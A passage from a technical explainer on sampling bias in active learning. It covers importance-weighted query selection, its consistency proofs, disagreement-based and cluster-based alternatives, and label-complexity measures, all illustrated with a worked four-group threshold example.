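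- On a data set about mushrooms, importance-weighted selection was close to random sampling while uncertainty sampling was again much worse, perhaps because it had ignored some regions entirely.
- On simulated lung cancer data, importance-weighted selection did worse than the other methods for some consumers, and removing the weights improved it.

Importance weighting seems to have made the labels reusable more often than uncertainty sampling did, though not always. Removing the weights helped in quite a few cases but hurt in others, so it is not a reliable fix either.

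A rare point can also get such a large weight that it distorts the classifier trained on the selected points. Van Tulder and Loog built a data set with two dense groups surrounded by a thin ring of outliers carrying the opposite labels. With 1,000 unlabelled points to choose from, a quadratic classifier had an error of 3.7% after importance-weighted selection and 2.3% after random selection. With 10,000 points, the errors were 2.1% and 1.6%. They had to tune the number of outliers to get this effect, and it did not appear with linear classifiers.

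### Where ignoring the bias did no visible harm

Many studies report gains from active learning without correcting for the bias. Silcock and Löwe cite Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), who found that uncertainty sampling far outperformed fixed data collection on tasks about pairs of texts, where positive examples are extremely rare. Random sampling finds so few positives in such tasks that even a biased sample can be a large improvement, as it was on AG News.

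A starting set from a keyword search can also be harmless overall. In *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification*, Levonian, Lee and colleagues simulated people labelling text and found that search could supply the first positive examples without making the classifier generalize worse, particularly when positives were rare. However, the labels were a poorer basis for estimating the classifier's performance. Ein-Dor and colleagues (2020) also started from a keyword query and found that active learning with BERT improved recall most. But they measured recall on the whole class, so, as Silcock and Löwe point out, the gain could have come from the kinds of document the query had already found.

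Active learning can even reduce a bias already in the data. *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation* (Danaee, Gaillochet and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated fraud-detection study by Weerts and colleagues (2023), in which ordinary uncertainty sampling explored groups that the original data had underrepresented and narrowed the differences in false positive rates. *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science* (Nair and Foppa, 2026) describes a database in which a tenth of the entries, chosen by uncertainty, gave about the same accuracy as the full set in predicting an electronic property. The database contained many near-repeats, so leaving most of it out barely reduced accuracy.

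Nair and Foppa nevertheless consider the bias a neglected problem in their field. Researchers usually judge active learning by the model's accuracy, without checking whether it covered the important regions of the data, and nobody has systematically tried weighting the labels. The lack of reported harm is therefore weak evidence that no harm occurred.

Danaee and colleagues measured group differences in a test that did not depend on starting from a biased sample. They generated synthetic brain scans in two groups, one with an extra deformation in a small structure called the left caudate, and trained a neural network to outline that structure. Each run started with 10 labelled scans and added four at a time. The deformed group was harder to learn. When the deformation was strong, a network trained only on scans without it scored 0.93 out of 1 on scans without it and 0.75 on scans with it.

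Standard uncertainty sampling, which averaged the network's uncertainty over the whole scan, queried the harder group less often, even when the starting set was balanced, although it should have favoured that group. It was frequently the worst method on both accuracy and the gap between groups. Danaee and colleagues think that variation elsewhere in the brain outweighed the uncertainty about the caudate. When they measured uncertainty only around the caudate, the learner queried the harder group more and the gap shrank. Giving extra priority to the group with the lower current score shrank it further, to about a quarter of the gap under standard uncertainty sampling in the strong-deformation scans, but this requires knowing the groups in advance. Random sampling often had the best raw accuracy, especially early on, although it left a larger gap than the two methods that focused on the caudate.

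## How does importance weighting remove the bias?

Importance weighting keeps the skewed sample but changes how much each label counts. If a learner queries one kind of point with probability 0.1, it leaves about nine such points unlabelled for every one it queries, so the queried point gets an importance weight of 10 and its label counts ten times. A point the learner was certain to query gets a weight of 1.

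Beygelzimer and colleagues turned this idea into a complete active learner for the stream setting and proved that it converges to the best classifier in the class whether or not the data are separable.

### The algorithm line by line

The learner starts with an empty set S of labelled examples. For each arriving point, numbered t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it does the following:

1. Receive the unlabelled point xₜ.
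2. Compute a query probability pₜ from xₜ and the record of earlier steps, which holds the earlier points, their query probabilities, the coin results and any labels obtained.
3. Toss a coin that lands heads with probability pₜ. On heads, ask for the label yₜ and add (xₜ, yₜ, 1/pₜ) to S. On tails, move on without a label.
4. Pick the classifier in H with the smallest weighted loss, Σ c · ℓ(h(x), y), summed over the examples (x, y, c) in S.

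Step 2 allows any rule for choosing pₜ, and most later work on this method concerns finding a good one. Step 4 is ordinary training with a weight on each example, and Beygelzimer and colleagues note that any learning algorithm that accepts weights can do it. For decision trees, they removed the weights through a second round of random selection that kept heavily weighted examples more often, then trained an ordinary tree on the examples that remained.

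After T points have arrived, the learner's estimate of the loss of a classifier h is

L_T(h) = (1/T) Σ (Qₜ/pₜ) · ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ),

where Qₜ is 1 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails. The sum runs over all T points that arrived. The unlabelled ones contribute zero to it, but they still count in T.

### Where the idea came from

The weights come from survey statistics. If a survey deliberately over-samples small towns, each small-town household must count for less in a national estimate. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, give the usual definition of a unit's weight as the inverse of its probability of entering the sample, and one can think of the weight as the number of units in the population that the sampled unit represents. The weighted sum of the sampled values is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson proposed in 1952. It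 is unbiased, but the estimate from any single sample can be far from the true value.

Strief and Meeden illustrate this with a simulated population of 2,000 units, from which they drew 500 samples of 50. When the quantity of interest was roughly proportional to each unit's chance of selection, the estimator's average error was 4.6. They then added 400 to every unit's value. This raises the true mean by exactly 400 and leaves the differences between units unchanged, yet the average error rose to 9.0. The weights in a sample almost never add up to the population size, so the estimator multiplies the added 400 by a slightly wrong count. This weakness matters for active learning because a learner compares classifiers whose losses often share a large common part.

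Sugiyama and Bach used importance weights in active learning before Beygelzimer and colleagues did. In *Active Learning for Misspecified Models*, Sugiyama studied regression, where the learner predicts a number, and let the learner choose how widely to spread its training points. He weighted each squared error by the density of test points at that location divided by the density of training points. This is the same correction as 1/p, because a stream learner that queries x with probability p(x) collects points with density proportional to p(x) times the population density. The population density divided by the training density is therefore proportional to 1/p(x).

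In one of Sugiyama's experiments, the learner fitted a quadratic curve to 100 noisy points from a true curve that also had a cubic term of varying size. The table gives the average squared error on test points, multiplied by 1,000.

| Size of the cubic term | Active, with weights | Active, without weights | Random points, without weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (model correct) | 1.99 | 1.34 | 2.60 |
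| 0.04 (model nearly correct) | 2.02 | 3.27 | 2.62 |
| 0.5 (model wrong) | 5.94 | 303 | 6.87 |

When the model is correct, the weights only add variance, and the learner does better without them. When the model is slightly wrong, the unweighted active learner does worse than random sampling. The curves for 0 and 0.04 look almost identical, so a researcher could not easily tell whether the model is correct or slightly wrong.

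Sugiyama's learner fixed its sampling density in advance. In *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models*, Bach let the density depend on the labels collected so far, for a family of models that includes logistic regression. He showed that if the model is wrong, the unweighted estimate generally converges to the wrong parameters, and that density-ratio weights remove this error. He also warned that the weights can vary so much that the estimate becomes unstable, so his algorithm limits their variance. His proof for an adaptive learner covers only a correct model and a sample that grows without limit. Beygelzimer and colleagues wanted a bound on the error after a given number of points, for an adaptive learner whose model is wrong.

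### Why the weighted loss is right on average

Take a classifier h chosen before any data arrive, and consider the contribution of the t-th point to the sum, (Qₜ/pₜ) · ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ). Hold everything fixed except the coin: the past, the point xₜ, and its label yₜ, which exists even if the learner never sees it. The loss ℓ is then a fixed number. With probability pₜ the coin lands heads and the contribution is ℓ/pₜ, and otherwise it is zero. The expected contribution is

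pₜ × (ℓ/pₜ) + (1 − pₜ) × 0 = ℓ.

Averaged over the coin flip, the point therefore contributes the same loss as it would if the learner had labelled everything. Since (xₜ, yₜ) is a random draw from the population, the expected value of ℓ is L(h). Each of the T terms has this expectation, so their mean, L_T(h), is an unbiased estimate of L(h).

The query probability can depend on earlier points and labels in any way, because it cancels in the expectation. The argument also doesn't use the hypothesis class, and *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) relies on this to claim that the labels are reusable.

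The proof covers a classifier fixed in advance. But in step 4, the learner fits its classifier to the sample, so overfitting bias remains.

### Repairing the four-group example

In the four-group example, the query loop settled on the threshold at 50, with an error of 5%, although the threshold at 11 has an error of 2.5%.

Suppose the learner is unsure only about group 3. It queries every point there, and every other point with probability 0.1. A stream of 10,000 points then gives these numbers on average:

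| Group | Points that arrive | Query probability | Labels | Weight | Labels × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 | 0.1 | 450 | 10 | 4,500 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| 3, lower half | 250 | 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 |
| 3, upper half | 250 | 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 |
| 4 | 4,500 | 0.1 | 450 | 10 | 4,500 |

The learner collects 1,450 labels. Without weights, the threshold at 50 makes 50 mistakes on them and the threshold at 11 makes 250, so the learner still picks the wrong one. With weights, the mistakes total 500 for the threshold at 50 and 250 for the threshold at 11. Dividing these totals by the 10,000 points that arrived gives 5% and 2.5%, the true error rates.

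The occasional random queries outside group 3 therefore do not fix the failure by themselves. They give the learner labels from group 2, which the original loop never had, but labels from the lower half of group 3 still outnumber them five to one. Without weights, the learner would need to query group 2 at more than half the rate of group 3 to choose the right threshold. That would take more than 5,250 labels out of 10,000 points, and the learner would have to know the right rate beforehand.

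The table shows averages, but the number of labels from group 2 varies from run to run. If the learner drew fewer than 25 labels from group 2 instead of the expected 50, the wrong threshold would have the lower weighted count of mistakes. With 10,000 points this happens less than once in 10,000 runs. With 1,000 points the chance is about 11%, holding the group sizes at their expected values. Group 2 then has about 50 points, of which the learner labels five on average, and the lower half of group 3 has 25 points with weight 1. If the learner draws two or fewer labels from group 2, they count as at most 20 mistakes against the threshold at 50, fewer than the 25 against the threshold at 11.

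A random sample of the same size, 145 labels, would pick the wrong threshold about 10% of the time, ignoring ties. The weights corrected the learner's long-run answer here but did not make it more accurate than random sampling with the same number of labels. The learner queried group 3 most frequently, while most of the uncertainty about the two thresholds came from not knowing how common group 2 is.

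A lower query probability outside group 3 makes this worse. If it is 0.01, the learner needs only about 595 labels for 10,000 points, but on average just five of them come from group 2, and each counts for 100 points. The learner then picks the wrong threshold about 12% of the time, compared with about 1% if it used a random sample of 595 labels.

### From unbiased to consistent

An unbiased estimate can have high variance, so unbiasedness alone does not ensure that the learner ends with the right classifier. The loss estimates for all classifiers in the class must be close to their true losses at the same time. Beygelzimer and colleagues give conditions for this in their Theorem 1, which assumes a probability floor, a constant p_min > 0 that no query probability falls below.

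The proof takes four steps. The loss always lies between 0 and 1.

1. For a fixed classifier h, let Uₜ = (Qₜ/pₜ) · ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ) − L(h), the amount by which the t-th contribution misses the true loss. By the argument above, Uₜ averages to zero given everything that happened before. The Uₜ are not independent, because pₜ depends on earlier labels, so the usual results for independent draws do not apply. The running total Zₜ = U₁ + … + Uₜ is a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value is always its current value, like the winnings of a gambler in a fair game.
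2. The floor limits how far the total can move in one step. No weight exceeds 1/p_min, so no Uₜ is larger than 1/p_min in either direction.
3. Azuma's inequality covers martingales with limited steps. The gambler who can win or lose only a limited amount per round is unlikely to be far ahead or behind after T rounds, where "far" means many times √T. Here, the chance that L_T(h) misses L(h) by more than λ/(p_min√T) is below 2e^(−λ²/2).
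4. This must hold for every classifier in the class. The chance that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, so λ has to be large enough that 2|H|e^(−λ²/2) equals δ, the total risk of failure that the learner accepts.

The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in H satisfies

|L_T(h) − L(h)| ≤ (√2/p_min) · √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/T).

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as T grows. If every estimate is within ε of the true loss, the classifier with the smallest weighted loss is at most 2ε worse than the best classifier in the class, so the learner is consistent. The proof doesn't require that some classifier be right everywhere or that label noise follow a pattern. It does require a finite class, but Beygelzimer and colleagues note that the argument extends to infinite classes of limited complexity, such as linear classifiers.

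In practice, the estimates are much more accurate than the theorem guarantees. With 1,000 thresholds, a minimum labelling probability (p_min) of 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, the theorem only guarantees that each estimate is within 46 percentage points of the truth after 10,000 points. To guarantee that it can separate the thresholds at 11 and 50, whose errors differ by 2.5 points, the learner would need about 13.6 million points. Even if it labelled every point, making p_min 1, it would need about 136,000 by the same formula. Yet in the worked example 10,000 points were nearly always enough, because the estimated error of the threshold at 50 typically differs from its true value of 5% by only about 0.7 points.

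Much of this gap arises because Azuma's inequality uses only the largest possible step, and most steps are much smaller. In their 2010 paper, Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated that the variance of each term is at most 1/pₜ, so the typical scatter grows with the square root of the weight, whereas the bound in Theorem 1 grows with the weight itself. They proved a sharper bound that reflects this smaller scatter. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe Theorem 1 as a safety guarantee. They calculate that the learner never needs more than 2/p_min² times the labels of an ordinary learner, which is 200 times as many when p_min is 0.1. This rules out permanent failure but does not imply that the learner will need fewer labels.

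### Setting the query probability by the spread of losses

With a constant floor, the learner queries labels for points that don't affect the choice of classifier. In the four-group example, nine-tenths of the stream comes from groups 1 and 4, and after a few hundred labels no plausible threshold lies deep inside either group. Loss-weighting, the rule that Beygelzimer and colleagues propose for step 2, replaces the constant floor with a query probability based on how much the remaining candidates differ.

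The learner keeps a version space Hₜ, which starts as the whole hypothesis class. After each point, it finds the smallest weighted loss among the surviving classifiers and removes those whose weighted loss exceeds this by more than a slack Δₜ:

Δₜ = √((8/t) · ln(2t(t+1)|H|²/δ)).

The slack narrows as t grows. When a point arrives, the learner sets its query probability to the largest difference in loss between any two survivors, for whichever label makes that difference largest:

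pₜ = max over f, g in Hₜ and over y of ℓ(f(xₜ), y) − ℓ(g(xₜ), y).

Suppose the classifiers output scores between −1 and 1, and the loss is half the distance between the score and the label, which is +1 or −1. If the surviving classifiers' scores for a point run from −0.1 to 0.2, the lowest- and highest-scoring ones have losses of 0.55 and 0.40 when the label is +1. The query probability is the difference, 0.15. If all the surviving classifiers gave the same score, the probability would be zero.

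Loss-weighting can safely use query probabilities close to zero, even though they produce very large weights, because the learner only needs to know which classifier is better, and that depends on differences between losses. Suppose two survivors have losses of 0.50 and 0.49 at a point and the rule gives p = 0.01. If the learner queries the point, their weighted losses are 50 and 49, which are far outside the original range of 0 to 1, but they differ by only 1. The rule sets pₜ at least as large as the difference in loss at xₜ between any two survivors, so the difference is at most 1 after division by pₜ. Most of the scatter in each estimate comes from the part of the loss that the two survivors share, and this part cancels in the comparison. Strief and Meeden's added 400 is also a shared part, and it would cancel in a comparison between two quantities measured on the same sample.

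This is how Beygelzimer and colleagues avoid needing a minimum query probability in their Theorem 2. They apply the martingale argument to the weighted difference in loss between two survivors, minus the true difference L(f) − L(g). Both differences are at most 1 in absolute value, so no step exceeds 2, however small the query probability. Azuma's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated and true differences agree to within Δ_T for every pair of survivors at every time T.

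The theorem has two conclusions, and both hold at all times with that same probability. First, the best classifier in the class is never removed. Its true loss is no higher than the current leader's, so its weighted loss can exceed the leader's only through sampling error, which is at most the slack. Second, any two surviving classifiers differ in true loss by at most 2Δ_T₋₁. Both were within the slack of the leader at the previous step, so their estimated losses differed by at most Δ_T₋₁, and sampling error can add at most another Δ_T₋₁. The learner returns a survivor, so its loss is within 2Δ_T₋₁ of the best classifier's. A learner that labelled all T points would have a guarantee of about the same strength.

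With zero-one loss, two classifiers have the same loss on a point if they agree, and losses that differ by 1 if they disagree, whichever label is correct. The query probability is therefore always 0 or 1, and every weight is 1. The learner queries a point exactly when two surviving classifiers disagree about it, as in the scheme of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner. The important change from that scheme is the slack, which stops one unlucky label from eliminating the best classifier. The weights vary only for graded losses, such as the logistic loss.

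In the four-group example with 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds and δ at 5%, the slack after 10,000 points is still 17 percentage points. The surviving thresholds run from about 6 to about 93, so the learner queries every point between those positions, about 39% of the stream. Groups 2 and 3 lie wholly inside this region, so the learner gets labels from both in their true proportions. It will already prefer the threshold at 11, but it does not remove the one at 50 until it has seen roughly 560,000 points.

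### Other ways to set the probability

The version space has drawbacks, which Beygelzimer and colleagues describe in their 2010 paper. Tracking it is difficult for linear classifiers and looks intractable for neural networks and decision trees. A modelling mistake or a rough approximation can also permanently remove the best classifier from it. The bound on the number of labels for loss-weighting applies only if the learner picks its final classifier from the version space.

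Their alternative rule uses the weighted labels so far to train two classifiers for each arriving point. One has the smallest weighted error in the whole class, and the other has the smallest weighted error among those that give this point the opposite label. If the gap between the two errors is small enough to be sampling noise, the learner queries the point with probability 1. For larger gaps, the query probability falls roughly with the inverse square of the gap, and also as the stream grows.

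Suppose the current best threshold is at 50 and a point from group 2 arrives. A threshold near 11 would label it differently, and the learner may have very little evidence against that threshold, so it queries the point. Later, with the best threshold at 11, a point arrives at position 2, deep inside group 1. The only thresholds that would label it + mislabel a further 36% of the population, so the learner is very unlikely to query it. But the probability of a query never reaches zero, and the final classifier can come from anywhere in the class. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, after n points, the final classifier's error is close to what an ordinary learner would reach with n labels.

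Beygelzimer and colleagues also tried a cruder rule in the original paper. They trained ten decision trees on resampled versions of the first tenth of the data and used them in place of the version space. The query probability was 0.1 plus 0.9 times the largest difference in loss between any two trees. The models in such a group can agree where they are all wrong. If ten thresholds were each fitted to starting labels from groups 1 and 4 alone, they would disagree only inside group 3, and the learner would query points in group 2 only with the minimum probability of 0.1. Theorem 1 covers this rule because of that minimum.

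In the blog post *The End of the Beginning of Active Learning*, Hsu and Langford describe the combined approach as querying points in proportion to how useful they are for telling near-optimal classifiers apart, and weighting each label by the inverse of its query probability. They declared "theory victory" for this approach but left open how tight the analysis is and how well it works beyond linear classifiers and decision trees.

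### What the weights require

The weights must be based on the true probability that each point is queried. Suppose a filter upstream of the learner drops 60% of the points in group 2 without recording it. Of the group's 500 points, 200 reach the learner, which queries 20 of them with a recorded probability of 0.1. Each of the 20 gets a weight of 10, so their weighted count is 200. This is below the 250 from the lower half of group 3, and the learner returns to the threshold at 50. The true query probability for a point in group 2 was 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so weights of 25 would have given the right answer. The coin toss in step 3 gives a known probability only for the learner's own part of the selection.

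The query probability must be above zero wherever the remaining candidate classifiers differ in loss, so that the learner cannot miss a group on which they differ. It can be zero where all the candidates have the same loss, because labels there could not help the learner choose between them. Beygelzimer and colleagues give an example in which most of the population sits at a single point where every linear classifier in the class predicts the same value, and loss-weighting never queries labels from that point. But this reasoning fails if the learner has wrongly eliminated the best classifier, as the scheme of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner can.

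Finally, the learner must fix the query probability pₜ before anyone sees the label, because a point's expected contribution equals its loss only if the coin lands heads with probability pₜ whatever the label turns out to be. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives a more general condition, due to Zadrozny (2004), under which weights based on x correct a selection effect if, among points with the same x, selection does not depend on y. A learner may use every earlier label to set pₜ, but not the label it is about to request. The people who supply labels can also break this condition. If they answer every query whose true label is − but skip 60% of those whose true label is +, group 2 again contributes a weighted count of 200 instead of 500, and the learner picks the threshold at 50 even though it tossed every coin correctly.

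The proofs also assume that the points in the stream are drawn independently from the population, as in ordinary supervised learning. Hsu and Langford discussed this assumption with readers of their post who label text. The words in a sentence are not independent, but labelling whole sentences wastes effort because only one or two words in each may need a person's attention. Langford suggested treating sentences as the independent units and dividing the number of examples by the range of the dependence, which gives an effective sample size smaller than the word count.

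## Can a learner avoid the bias without weights?

Importance weights correct a skewed sample after the learner has collected it. Dasgupta's *Recent advances in active learning* lists two other ways to manage sampling bias. The learner can label every point, querying some labels and inferring the rest, so that its training set keeps the proportions of the population. Or it can divide the data into regions and query at random within each one.

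### Querying only where classifiers disagree

*Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) presents a scheme that already infers some labels, since it queries a point only if hypotheses in the version space label it differently. Suppose the hypotheses are all the straight lines in the plane, and the learner has labels for six points. A seventh arrives deep among the − points. Every line that separates the first six correctly also puts the seventh on the − side, so the learner labels it − without querying it.

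On separable data, this learner has no sampling bias. The best classifier makes no mistakes, so it always stays in the version space, and any label that all classifiers in the version space agree on must be the true one. Every point in the stream ends up with its correct label, so the learner trains on an ordinary random sample but requests only some of the labels.

The learner can decide whether to query a point without storing the version space. As Dasgupta explains, it can train one classifier on all labels so far plus the new point marked +, and another with the new point marked −. If both fit their labels perfectly, classifiers in the version space disagree about the point, and the learner queries it. If only one does, the learner infers the label it was trained with for the new point.

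When the data are not separable, a single mistake can eliminate the best classifier, as happened one time in three on the four groups. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, add that searching for a boundary tends to lead the learner to the points with the noisiest labels, so it eliminates classifiers on the least reliable evidence.

### Keeping every classifier that is close to the best

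Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni (2007), in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, changed the rule for elimination. Their learner keeps a set S of points with inferred labels and a set T of points with queried labels. For each arriving point x, it does the following:

1. Among the classifiers that agree with every label in S and label x as +, find the one with the fewest mistakes on T. Call it h₊.
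2. Do the same for −, and call the result h₋.
3. Compare the error rates of h₊ and h₋ on S and T together. If h₊ is worse by more than a slack Δ, add x to S with the label −. If h₋ is worse by more than Δ, add x to S with the label +.
4. Otherwise, query x and add it to T with the label received.

If every classifier that agrees with all of S gives x the same label, the learner infers that label. At the end, it returns the classifier that agrees with all of S and makes the fewest mistakes on T.

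The final classifier may contradict labels in T, which came from a person, but not labels in S, which the learner inferred. Dasgupta and colleagues admit that this is counterintuitive, but it makes sense because the learner is looking for the best classifier in the class, which may get some true labels wrong. An inferred label is correct if it matches the best classifier's label for that point, even if it differs from the true label.

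After n points, the slack is

Δ = β² + β(√err(h₊) + √err(h₋)),

where err is the error rate on S and T. The quantity β shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d ln n / n), and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the hypothesis class is (1 for thresholds). The slack is smaller when both classifiers make few mistakes, because low error rates vary less from sample to sample.

### The four groups again

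The usual query loop started with ten labels in groups 1 and 4, fitted one threshold at 51, and never queried group 2. The learner of Dasgupta and colleagues instead compares two thresholds when a point from group 2 arrives. Here h₊ could be the threshold at 11 and h₋ the one at 51. Neither makes a mistake on the ten labels, so the learner queries the point.

At first, Δ is so large that the learner queries everything. With a 5% risk of failure, the published formula gives about 870 queries before the first inferred label. After 10,000 points, the learner still queries about a fifth of the stream, including all of groups 2 and 3 and the inner edges of groups 1 and 4. The learner needs about 62,000 points to rule out the threshold at 50. Loss-weighting, whose slack does not depend on how small the errors are, needed about 560,000.

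The learner then starts to infer + for every point in the lower half of group 3, because the best threshold, at 11, labels them +. All these inferred labels are wrong. We can compare three thresholds on the next 10,000 points, about 250 of which come from the lower half of group 3. The learner has not yet ruled out the threshold at 12.5, which mislabels a quarter of group 2.

| Threshold | Status | Mistakes by true labels | Mistakes by the learner's labels |
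|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | in contention | 250 | 0 |
| 12.5 | in contention | 375 | 125 |
| 50 | eliminated | 500 | 750 |

The thresholds at 11 and 12.5 each appear to make 250 fewer mistakes under the learner's labels than they really make. The gap between them is 125 mistakes under both the learner's labels and the true ones, so the wrong labels do not affect which threshold the learner prefers.

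This holds in general because all surviving classifiers agree with every inferred label. On each such point they are all right or all wrong together, so replacing the true label with the inferred one changes every survivor's error by the same amount. If h and h′ are two survivors, err is the error on true labels and êrr is the error on the learner's labels, then

err(h) − err(h′) = êrr(h) − êrr(h′).

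The learner can compute the right-hand side. The left-hand side comes from a random sample of the population with its true labels, so the usual bounds on sampling error apply to it.

The proportions are also correct without weights, because the queried points include every point in the stream on which two survivors disagree. Such a point cannot be in S, since both survivors agree with S, so the learner must have queried it.

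The table also shows that this protection does not cover eliminated classifiers. The inferred labels raise the gap between the thresholds at 50 and 11 from 250 mistakes to 750. If the learner had eliminated the threshold at 11 through bad luck instead, its inferred labels would have counted against that threshold from then on, and the learner could not have recovered.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the best classifier h\* is never eliminated. Suppose h\* agrees with all labels inferred so far, and the learner now infers − for a new point because h₊ is worse than h₋ by more than Δ. If h\* labelled the point +, it would have been a candidate in step 1, so it could do no better than h₊ on the learner's labels. It would then be worse than h₋ by more than sampling error can explain, so its true error would be higher than that of h₋. This is impossible for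 the best classifier, so h\* must label the point −. The same argument applies to each later point. The final classifier is then about as accurate as one an ordinary learner would get from labels for the whole stream.

### Sampling afresh from the disagreement region

A year earlier, Balcan and colleagues had published A² (short for "agnostic active"), which they describe as the first active learner to work with any kind of label noise. It works in rounds and infers no labels:

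1. Draw random points from the region where the surviving classifiers disagree, and query all of them.
2. Use these labels to compute an upper and a lower bound on each survivor's error within the region.
3. Eliminate every classifier whose lower bound is above the smallest upper bound.
4. When the region has shrunk to half its size or less, discard the labels and start a new round in the smaller region.

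All survivors make the same predictions outside the region, and therefore the same errors, so the learner can compare them using only points inside it. Suppose the survivors on the four groups are the thresholds from 8 to 92. They disagree on 28% of the population, which consists of all of groups 2 and 3 and a fifth of each large group. The errors of the thresholds at 11 and 50 differ by 2.5 percentage points on the whole population, but by 8.9 points within the region, where they are 8.9% and 17.9%.

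Because A² does not need to measure the shared error, it can sometimes find a nearly optimal classifier with fewer labels than it would take to estimate that classifier's error rate. Balcan and colleagues call this "almost contradictory".

As originally written, A² must explicitly track the set of surviving classifiers, which is impractical for most classes. Dasgupta and colleagues showed that it could use constrained training instead, as their own learner does. A² still throws away its labels after each round, whereas their learner keeps every label in one growing sample.

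### Random queries within clusters

Hierarchical sampling, the method of Dasgupta and Hsu, starts from a fixed pool and does not need a hypothesis class to choose its queries. A standard clustering program first arranges the unlabelled points in a tree. The root is the whole pool, each cluster splits into two smaller ones, and each leaf is a single point. The learner then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the whole pool as the only cluster.
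2. Choose a cluster and query a random point from it.
3. Update the label counts of every cluster in the tree that contains the point, and compute a confidence interval for the share of each label in each of them.
4. Replace a cluster with smaller ones from the tree if the counts show that this lowers the estimated error.
5. When the budget runs out, give every point the majority label of its cluster, and train any classifier on the fully labelled pool.

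The learner chooses a cluster and then queries the label of a random point in it, so the labels from each cluster are a fair sample of that cluster. They remain useful after a split, because a random point from a cluster is also a random point from whichever part it falls in. This requires that the splits not depend on the labels, so the learner builds the tree of clusters before querying any.

On the four groups, the first split might put groups 1 and 2 in a left cluster and groups 3 and 4 in a right one. Nine-tenths of the left cluster is −, so there is a 12% chance that the first 20 labels from it are all −. The learner would then temporarily mislabel group 2. But twenty straight − labels are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a + share of up to 14%. The usual rule samples each cluster with probability proportional to its size times the upper bound on its error. The left cluster is half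 the pool and its bound is well above zero, so the learner keeps drawing from it and eventually reaches group 2.

If the tree also separates the two halves of group 3, every point can get its true label. A threshold classifier trained on these labeled points will pick 11, because all four groups are present in their true proportions.

Dasgupta and Hsu tested whether hierarchical sampling finds rare classes, using a data set of 43,500 records in seven classes. The smallest class made up 0.014% of the records, or about six. Random sampling needed over 8,000 queries to find at least one example of each class, and hierarchical sampling needed 880.

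On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the tree contained a set of 50 clusters whose majority labels were wrong for only 12% of the images, and the learner used 400 labels to find a set about as good. Uncertainty sampling overtook hierarchical sampling after about 2,000 labels and seemed to beat a classifier trained on all the correct labels. Dasgupta and Hsu attribute this to "fortunate sampling bias". Hierarchical sampling misses such gains because it aims for the result that full labelling would give.

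The method saves labels only if the clusters roughly match the classes. When Dasgupta and Hsu represented newsgroup posts as simple word counts, the clusters were poor, and they had to try other representations. Active sampling can also do worse than choosing clusters by size alone. Suppose two clusters each hold half the pool, one with 5% minority labels and the other with 50%. The learner queries the second about ten times as often. If no split can improve the second cluster but a split would make the first one pure, most of those queries are wasted. Dasgupta and Hsu show that, apart from sampling error, the learner's error is still at most about twice that of any good set of clusters in the tree.

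### What each method assumes and computes

| Method | What it assumes | What it computes | Effect of a poor approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the other labels | Points are random draws from the population, and the final classifier comes from the class used for inference | Two constrained fits for each arriving point, and a valid bound on sampling error | A wrong elimination is permanent |
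| Weight the queried labels | Points are random draws, with known query probabilities above zero wherever candidates differ | A query probability for each point, and weighted training | A badly chosen probability adds variance but no bias |
| Sample within clusters | A fixed pool, and a tree built without using the labels | One clustering of the pool, then simple counts | Poor clusters save few labels, but the error estimates remain valid |

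Inferred labels are the least reusable of the three. A classifier with three switches could label all four groups correctly, but if it trained on a long stream in which the learner had wrongly marked the lower half of group 3 as +, it would learn that error.

Inferring labels is also the hardest method to run for large models. The guarantee requires finding the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes while satisfying the constraints in S. Dasgupta notes that this is intractable even for linear classifiers in high dimensions, and the proof does not cover the smooth loss that programs usually minimize in place of the error rate. The method needs two fits per point, or 20,000 training runs for a stream of 10,000 points.

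The bound would be a problem even with unlimited computing power. Two error rates can differ by at most 1, so the learner cannot infer a label from their difference until β² falls below 1. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a neural network, this takes about 44 million points, all of which the learner has to query. A flexible network can usually fit either label for a new point without changing its predictions elsewhere. The two fits then have almost the same error, so the learner has no reason to infer either label.

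Dasgupta simulated a learner with a perfect bound, setting the slack to the smallest value that kept the best classifier. On ten-dimensional data, the learner queried fewer than 70 of 500 points. Setting the slack this way is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the best classifier's error beforehand.

Importance weighting is more robust to shortcuts. For linear classifiers, Dasgupta describes a version that replaces the two fits with two small adjustments to the current classifier. The resulting query probabilities only approximate the intended ones, but the weights are still correct because the learner records the same probabilities it uses to choose queries at random.

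## How many labels do these methods save?

A learner that queries every point in the stream is consistent but saves no labels. The cost of labeling depends on a method's label complexity, the number of labels it needs to reach a given error. Binary search for a threshold needs about 20 labels instead of a million, but it relies on separable data. When even the best classifier in the class makes mistakes, the saving is much smaller and depends mainly on that classifier's error rate.

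### The disagreement coefficient

Most bounds on the number of labels use a quantity that Steve Hanneke introduced in 2007, the disagreement coefficient θ. Start from the best classifier h\* and collect every classifier in the class that differs from it on at most a share r of the population. The disagreement region DIS(h\*, r) contains each point that at least one of these classifiers labels differently from h\*. The coefficient is the largest ratio of the region's size to r:

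θ = sup over r > 0 of Pr(x ∈ DIS(h\*, r)) / r.

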